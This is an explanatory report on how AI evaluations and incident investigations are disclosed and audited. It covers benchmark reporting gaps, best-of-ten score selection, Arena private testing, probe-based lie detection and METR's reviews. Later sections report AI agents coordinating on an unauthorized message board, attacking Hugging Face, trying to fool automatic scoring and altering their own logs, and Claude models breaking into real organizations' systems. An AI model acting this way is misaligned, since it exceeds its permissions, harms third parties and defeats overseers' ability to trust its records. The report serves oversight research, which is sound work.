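Published results rarely include even the basic test settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and sorted them into about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Of these combinations, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on how much text the model could write was missing from 95.6 percent, and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is, from 93.9 percent. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also need a record of the plan and limits for each run, and none of the results had one.

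Developers' own reports were the least complete. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders disclosed an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings, and the developers disclosed none. Some settings may appear in documents outside the database, which would make the true gap smaller.

Few results get a second check. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, the result came from a single party. In 181 cases, several organizations had reported the same measure, and in 52 percent of those their scores differed by more than 5 percent, the threshold Reuel and colleagues chose. Without the evaluation settings, a reader can't tell whether such a difference comes from a mistake, a different prompt or luck.

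### The best of ten

Luck can raise a reported score substantially if the developer runs several tests and reports only the best result. Suppose a developer makes ten variants of a model, and each would average 60 points over unlimited tests. A single test has a standard error of 2 points, so its result is typically about 2 points too high or too low. The developer tests each variant once and publishes the highest score.

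A score of 63 is 1.5 standard errors above the true value. Assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that one variant scores below 63 is 0.933. The chance that all ten do is

0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

Half of the time, then, the best score is 63 or higher. The average of the highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54, so the expected best score is

60 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 63.1.

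The developer gains about 3 points although no variant is better than any other. The gain grows slowly as the number of variants increases.

| Variants tested | Expected gain from luck alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

Publishing the margin of error doesn't correct for choosing the best score. With a single test, there is a 2.5 percent chance that the true score lies below the usual 95 percent interval. If the developer runs ten tests and reports only the best score with the usual interval around it, the chance rises to 22 percent. A developer who wanted a model to look less capable of helping with a weapon could instead report the lowest of the ten scores, which would be about 57.

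A reader who knows there were ten variants can roughly correct for luck by subtracting 3 points. The developer could also retest the winner, whose expected score on the new test would be 60. In practice, variants differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is usually real and would appear again on a second test. A reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much of the lead is luck.

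### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, which AI companies use in their marketing. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested several unreleased variants at once under anonymous names and could then choose which to publish. They counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle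 images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories, and concluded that only some developers knew they could test this way.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of those models to voters less often than competing models.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured the benefit of private testing by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, also submitted for the paper, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

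Chance can explain the difference between the identical copies' scores. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If this was the usual 95 percent margin, the standard error was a little over 10 points, and the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. Arena similarly noted in its reply that the two margins overlapped. But a developer who published only the higher score would still benefit.

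The two sides disagreed most about how much a developer gains from testing many variants. Singh and colleagues reported inconsistent results from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. In Arena's own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes added about 11 points, and this gain shrank toward zero as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model.

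Arena has the better argument about luck, because a lucky winner's score will fall as more people vote on it. A model with an 11-point lead also wins only about 52 percent of the votes against an otherwise equal rival. But even small gains can decide which model ranks first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reported that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top-ranked model by removing two of 57,477 votes.

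More votes don't help if the developer has picked a variant that is good at winning votes but no better at other work. Arena said Meta's entry for Llama 4 was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reported that the ordinary version performed significantly worse when Meta submitted it. The votes were genuine, but readers had applied the customized version's score to a different model.

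Private testing also gives developers data they can train on. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, and the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena replied that this benchmark has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result might not carry over to human voters.

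Arena denied favoring large companies. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's system could handle, and that larger companies submitted more because they made more. It also promised some changes.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to stop developers from withdrawing scores and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time, but Arena did neither. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. If a developer later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the released model has enough votes. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. A developer who wants a score on the leaderboard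 before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release.

The fresh votes remove most of the effect of luck on the scores, and the written confirmation would make a repeat of the Llama 4 confusion less likely. But the policy does not require Arena or the developer to publish how many variants the developer tried.

Arena has also started selling evaluations to companies it ranks. The company, then called LMArena, said these sales had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million by December 2025 (LMArena, 2026). Gujarat's auditors had a similar conflict of interest, but Arena has less room to adjust a result for a client because its rankings depend on public votes.

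### Reporting standards and how well companies meet them

Researchers have proposed several checklists of what to publish with a test result. Staufer, Yang and colleagues found no established standard for reporting how an audit was done, so they wrote a checklist for outside evaluations in *Audit Cards* (2025). It covers the context of the audit, including how much access the auditor had, so that readers can tell whether an auditor who found nothing had looked everywhere or had been allowed to see very little.

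*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Several match the items in the table above. Under the criteria, a report should give the exact model version, the prompting methods, the grading process and the number of runs, and should state whether the model's safety restrictions were active. It should also compare the model with human experts where possible and state what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

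METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, published on June 27, 2025, according to METR's *Updates*, goes beyond individual tests. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, it lists information about training and about the abilities of internal models, including unreleased ones. METR acknowledged that such disclosure could leak competitive information or discourage companies from looking for risks, and suggested that companies could share some of the information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

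Government guidance is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST said its AI center had recently released draft best practices for automated benchmark tests and invited public comment on them (NIST, 2026).

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to review three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Some criteria did not apply to every test.

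| Report | Criteria at least partly met, on its most fully reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

OpenAI's report was much less thorough on another test, a set of long-form questions about biological risks, where it met only 8 of 22 criteria.

Much of this looks fixable, because 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted across the reports had been fully or partly met by at least one company. No company had met the other seven. None gave an example question from a test, full details of how it had prompted the model, or specific conditions under which it would abandon its conclusions.

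Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, which made its results hard to interpret. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test, but it makes the results look much more worrying than the comparison with the previous Gemini, which showed only a modest improvement.

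These figures can't show how well companies follow STREAM, because all three reports came out before it did. Reed and colleagues also chose unusually detailed reports, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. McCaslin helped write both the standard and the comparison, and another researcher might have judged some borderline cases differently.

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Publishing a full set of questions could help someone make a weapon, or ruin the test by putting the answers into future models' training data. To address the security concern, STREAM gives credit when an outsider has confirmed the withheld information. Reed and colleagues also argue that a company could publish one example question, partly redacted if necessary, and lose little of the benefit of keeping the rest private. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about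 biological weapons in such general terms that readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something.

STREAM's checklist does not require a company to list every test it ran, so a company could satisfy every item for the tests it reports and leave out another test entirely. An outside evaluator can ask for such a list but may have to trust the answer. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Those answers were management assertions, much like the description of privacy controls that Facebook gave PwC, although METR chose the questions.

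### What an outsider can learn from the model itself

An outsider who repeats a test can choose the prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and grading rules, and keep all the transcripts. SecureBio found an improvement this way when it tested o3 and o1, without any of OpenAI's records.

If a developer reports a score of 63 and an outside tester gets 60, the published score was probably too high. But the tester can't tell whether the developer picked the best of ten variants or tested one and got lucky. The tester also can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them use it.

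Researchers have therefore asked how much more an auditor could learn by looking inside a model. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send questions and read answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much the extra access helps and tests whether more questions or more computing power can replace it.

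They simulated an auditor by training a small neural network, called a probe, to do each of three auditing tasks. They then varied three resources:

- access, which ranged from the model's final answer, through its numerical confidence, to the internal calculations in its successive layers;
- data, meaning the number of questions or transcripts the auditor had;
- computing power, represented by the size of the probe.

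They ran each combination 64 times with different random starting conditions, to separate the effect of the resources from chance.

| Auditor's task | Models audited | Range of data | Most useful resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 questions per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 questions per model | Access |
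| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access, mostly to one layer |

The classifiers were simple models that made yes-or-no decisions from five pieces of information. For the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a model approved 60 percent of one group's loan applications and 50 percent of the other's, the gap would be 0.10. Asking more questions cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's answers, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them.

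In the manipulation task, the auditor's probe had to detect when a company was faking its answers. For example, if an auditor asks how a loan model treats a particular applicant, a dishonest company could run the model on a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision and report that answer instead.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of questions. Adding the model's numerical confidence raised the score by 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the answer added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the question 0.05. More questions raised the score only when the auditor could see more than the answers,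 and only up to about 100 questions per model.

If a company refuses access to a model's internals, an auditor checking fairness could reasonably agree to ask the model more questions instead, but an auditor who suspects manipulated answers could not. Even with full access, the average score was only about 0.69, which would leave many manipulated answers undetected.

The experiment also made the auditor's job easier in one way. The dishonest company supplied genuine internal calculations from the substituted applicant, and the probe could detect that they did not fit the question. A company prepared to fake an answer might fake the calculations too. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder, but an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to catch it.

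The lie-detection task used language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. On average, access to the layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 transcripts, the probe scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98.

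The results differed between models, however. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model when it used only the text of the replies. Mistral's model was also the exception to the pattern, because access to deeper layers kept helping and extra transcripts could make up for missing access. Requiring the same level of access for every model would give some auditors more than they needed and others too little.

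With the most access and data, the probe's average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie in its training examples to 0.67 on other kinds. In one of those other kinds, a model changed its usual answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. The probe detected this no better than chance in the two models with the most data reported, Meta's Llama and Mistral's. Extra transcripts often lowered the scores on other kinds of lies further, perhaps because the probe was learning details specific to the original lies. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception should therefore put little weight on such a probe finding none.

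In a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested human investigators instead of probes. Teams had to work out a language model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that investigators with access to the training data and the model's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, uncovered the objective, while a team that could only send the model questions did not.

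The result supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but one unsuccessful team is a small sample. The game also can't show how much the weights alone helped, because the successful investigators had the training data too. The objective might have been much harder to find without those data, which are part of the developer's records.

None of these experiments measured what an auditor gains from a company's logs or internal documents. Goyal and colleagues list both as resources that future work could test. Looking inside a model may help an auditor judge whether its answers are honest, but a published model's weights don't show that nine other variants scored lower.

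## What happened when outsiders tested whether an AI company's transcripts were complete?

In July and August 2026, three outside researchers investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI using the company's logs and measured how much of the record they lacked. OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks on which each AI agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents instead communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

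OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it announced this publicly on July 21.

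OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the agents' behavior. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood described what the agents had done and how complete the evidence was in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### What OpenAI agreed to

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The investigators would find out which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked to add the seventh question, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior.

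The agreement left out several questions that METR had listed for investigations of this kind: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later.

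The investigators could not run the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model". About 90 percent of the transcripts in the largest set they received came from this model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from testing whether, for example, different instructions would have changed the model's behavior.

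METR also could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It could request more data and question staff, and it spoke to nine researchers in some depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. At OpenAI, METR had interviews from the start and received nearly complete transcripts at the end, but it never got access to the model.

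METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators said that no other redaction mattered to their conclusions unless they had marked it.

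### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators began with about 80 selected transcripts and roughly 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board, which had 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data were.

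On August 3, they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data but said they were willing to go ahead with what they had, as long as the report described the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying that assembling everything would take substantial extra time.

OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6, partly to explain how it had chosen the transcripts, which now numbered about 285. Staff had searched for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities that the agents had used. This is a natural way to find relevant transcripts quickly, but it could easily miss an agent that had helped in a way the company didn't already know about.

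The investigators then measured how much was missing. On August 7, they told OpenAI that the 285 transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the activity related to the attack. On August 12, OpenAI confirmed this with a larger test and invited them back to analyze a fuller set. OpenAI may have been collecting that set anyway, but a company probably finds it harder to ignore a measured gap than a general concern that the records are incomplete.

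On August 15 and 16, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. OpenAI had selected every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the message board's location. An outsider can work out that such a simple rule would miss agents that never used the board. It is much harder to work out what would be missed by a long list of keywords based on what the company thinks happened.

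### Testing for missing transcripts

Suppose an office gives an investigator diaries that it says come from everyone who has written on its noticeboard. The investigator picks 100 notes from the board at random and looks for each one in the diaries. If only 30 turn up, about 70 percent of the notes on the board probably came from people whose diaries are missing. Auditors use a similar method to find unrecorded sales, checking shipping documents against sales records.

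OpenAI supplied both the agents' messages and their transcripts, but the agents had written the messages, and the choice of transcripts did not affect which messages were on the board.

On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages and had an AI agent trace them to the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent traced only three of these. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six in total. The first search had therefore missed three of those six, so a low count can come from poor searching as well as from missing transcripts.

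Fifteen messages are also a very small sample, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of attack messages the transcripts covered runs from 4 to 48 percent. If the true share were 48 percent, three or fewer of the fifteen would match about one time in 40, and if it were 4 percent, three or more would match about as often.

OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. It narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25 percent of these to the 285 transcripts. Because the search had missed some matches, OpenAI estimated that the real figure was roughly 30 percent.

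With the final set of transcripts, the investigators drew 100 new messages and told the AI agent to search exhaustively and try other methods if its first attempts failed. It traced 99 of the messages to an agent in the set.

| Transcripts | Messages sampled | Traced | 95% range, from sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285, first search | 15 | 3 (20%) | 4–48% |
| About 285, OpenAI's closer search | 15 | 6 (40%) | 16–68% |
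| About 285, OpenAI's larger sample | About 300 | About 25% | 20–30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 | 99 (99%) | 95% to nearly 100% |

The first search suggested that more than half of the attack activity was missing. The six matches from the closer search made this less certain, and OpenAI's larger sample settled the question.

The tests in the first three rows cover only messages about the attack, while the test in the last row covers messages on any subject. But with 99 matches out of 100, a large gap in any common kind of message is unlikely. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the final set had written well over 95 percent of the messages. This is probably right, although a sample of 100 can't rule out a figure of 95 percent or slightly less.

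Some of the agents' transcripts were incomplete. The AI agent found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 of the 100 cases. In three others, the transcript ended before its agent apparently wrote the message, and in two, a restart of the agent's computing environment had wiped that part of the record. The investigators therefore estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, even though they had transcripts from nearly every agent.

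### What the test could miss

The test started from messages on one board, so it could not detect an agent that only read the board or one that communicated elsewhere. The investigators knew of several other channels, including outside websites. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorized communication on the software system that hosted it. The investigators found this consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully. Their scans of the transcripts suggested that only a small minority of the communication took place elsewhere.

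Agents might also have deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The investigators saw only failed attempts to delete messages and thought a successful deletion unlikely, but they could not rule it out.

The investigators also had trouble reading the transcripts they had. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. In one case, it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

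The same model did the tracing. The mistakes found in the first test were missed matches, which made the data look less complete than they were. False matches would have the opposite effect, so the figure of 99 depends partly on how well the model judged each match.

OpenAI also controlled how fast the outsiders could work. It let them process 40 million tokens a minute at first, then raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. An overseer with all the transcripts but only a tenth of the computing capacity might have had to leave many unread.

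### How the findings changed

If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its conclusions would have been based on about 285 transcripts covering roughly 30 percent of the attack activity, and nobody would have measured how much was missing.

After the second visit, the investigators understood the agents' reasoning better and could sort the messages into basic types, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the cooperation was. With the final set, they could identify which agents had written and read particular messages, and so reconstruct large joint projects in order. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was usually the name of an agent that assigned work to many others. They had previously taken it for a stage of some project.

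Some important evidence came very late. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra recalls discovering on the second-to-last day that some agents had altered parts of their own logs. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas Cotra had initially expected a few agents trying to steal the answers to their tests.

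The investigators also had more time and better methods, so more data was not the only reason for these changes. But a chain of messages is hard to follow when most of the people or agents who wrote them are missing from the file.

### Objections to OpenAI's terms

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

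The timeline supports their point. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them much more data, but it could have refused, and they would then have had to publish with the gaps or not at all. Another company, or OpenAI after a more embarrassing incident, might not invite them back.

Critics also objected to the dates covered. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May, and OpenAI reported that agents had broken into its systems between July 13 and July 19. The public depends on OpenAI's own account for those periods. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. Forlini noted that the report also left out the exact prompt OpenAI's staff had given the agents.

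Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They said these concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions on the seven questions. They also argued that it was valuable to bring in outsiders early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

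Their concern about discouraging other companies is reasonable, since a harsh report could mean that no outsiders investigate the next incident. But it also gives investigators a reason to soften what they write, much as Gujarat's auditors had a reason to please the plants that hired them. Readers can't tell which decisions this affected. The coverage figures are less open to this suspicion than most of the report, because OpenAI itself confirmed that about 70 percent of the attack activity was missing from the data it first supplied, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap. However, only people with access to the data can repeat the final test.

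### The transcripts Anthropic missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started on July 23, found three incidents by the next day and published them a week later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built them had noticed.

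In September, Anthropic disclosed that the set of 141,006 runs was incomplete. Its search, which used AI agents to save time, had missed some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was preparing its own investigation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organization's system in January. Anthropic had previously dated the earliest incidents to April.

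An auditor who took the 141,006 runs as the complete list could not have found the fourth incident. There is no sign that Anthropic was hiding it. It seems not to have known which of its tests had internet access, because everyone involved believed none did. A company can therefore assure an overseer in good faith that its list is complete and still be wrong.

Anthropic found the missing transcripts before METR had examined them. Preparing for an outside investigation was enough to make the company look again. This benefit is easy to overlook when judging an overseer only by what it discovers itself.

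The fourth incident, from January, also complicated Anthropic's explanation of the first three. In July, the company had attributed most of the behavior to models believing that the real systems they attacked were part of a simulation. But according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model in the fourth incident never reasoned that it was in a simulation. It mostly treated the systems it attacked as an authorized part of the exercise, and never questioned whether it had permission.

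By September, Anthropic had also revised its view of the original three after studying the same transcripts more closely and rerunning the models from various points in them. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It regretted having made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, a mistake that finding the missing transcripts could not have corrected.

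After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before, including some from many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

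Finding all four again is a useful check but a weak one. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four with a probability of

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06,

or about one time in 16. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like, so an unfamiliar kind of incident could be harder to find. A stronger test would be to plant artificial incidents that the people running the search don't know about and count how many they find. Alternatively, an outsider could start from a separate record, such as the network's log of outgoing connections, and trace a random sample back to transcripts.

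Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, on terms that included transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. METR's November report on Anthropic covered the pace of the company's AI research and was separate from this investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* pointed out.

In October, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reported that Anthropic had disclosed further unintended actions by its models, which the White House said the company had discovered in late September. In one case, a model had sent a police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic considered these cases less severe than the first four, so they do not contradict its earlier statement, which ruled out only other incidents at least as serious as those four. But an overseer who took that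 statement to mean there were no other incidents would have had no reason to ask about them.

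## Who decides what outside evaluators of AI companies may see and publish?

OpenAI let METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts, and Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate four incidents, but each company had to accept the terms first. Such terms determine who searches for the evidence, which questions the evaluators may answer, and whether the company can block or edit what they publish. METR has worked under several of these agreements since 2025, and the terms have changed considerably.

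### Reviewing Anthropic's own case

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic drafted a report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft, showed the team its planned redactions, and asked the team to comment publicly on both.

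METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the other private material the team received. Anthropic shared a draft critique by an internal team, samples of data from its tests of the models' behavior, and evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed an internal danger threshold. It also filled in an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions, similar to the one METR had given OpenAI for GPT-5. One assumption was that Anthropic had told METR everything its researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic's answer on completeness was still a management assertion, and METR could not publish it.

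To test the answers, METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew of an error could object, and to let METR interview employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact these and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had completed only one interview. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview, but a single interview is weak support for ten assumptions.

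Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for what it writes may learn to leave out its bad intentions, which would hide them from people monitoring the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company had apparently not checked thoroughly before giving its first answer.

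METR also considered whether the stated reasons for the redactions were fair, whether they outweighed the public's interest in the information, and whether any hidden passage affected METR's disagreements with Anthropic. Anthropic had marked each of the small redactions where it occurred. They mostly concerned how the company trains its models and filters their training data. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarize some hidden comparisons between Opus 4 and other models because METR's conclusions depended on them. Anthropic then added a description of the evidence it had shared, without the figures.

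METR agreed that the risk was low, but it thought Anthropic had overstated how far its evidence ruled out two possibilities. Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim almost by instinct, without ever writing it down, or it might recognize a test and behave better during it.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR published both counts and explained that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. By contrast, when PwC changed its report for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, the regulator had no sign that anything had been removed. Anthropic had a right to review METR's text before publication, under a confidentiality agreement, and made no changes.

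### Redactions leave a mark, but omissions may not

In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one for the February 11 version and one for the March 3 version. It recommended reading the review of the February version first. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. Some of its confidence came from evidence outside the company's case, namely that the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

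According to METR (2026), Anthropic labeled four of the report's five redactions as protecting intellectual property, but one of the four contained none and was only commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The wrong label did little harm here, but only someone who had read the redacted passage could have noticed the error.

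METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked a danger that could come earlier, if AI greatly accelerated research without fully automating it.

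METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests of the model supported the conclusion, as did the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. Anyone who read only that METR agreed would not have known that METR found the company's evidence inadequate.

In this case, Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions, but it relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, the survey and its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this material through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A redaction shows readers that something is missing, but a company that summarizes its evidence in a sentence and never puts the details in the report has nothing to redact. The number of redactions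 is therefore a poor guide to how much a company has withheld.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR obtained better publication rights for the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. The four participating companies had no veto over the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

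The companies could also avoid bad publicity by withdrawing. METR let each company withdraw silently at any point until that company approved the use of its information. To the public, a company that withdrew would have looked like one that never joined. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but the report's readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left.

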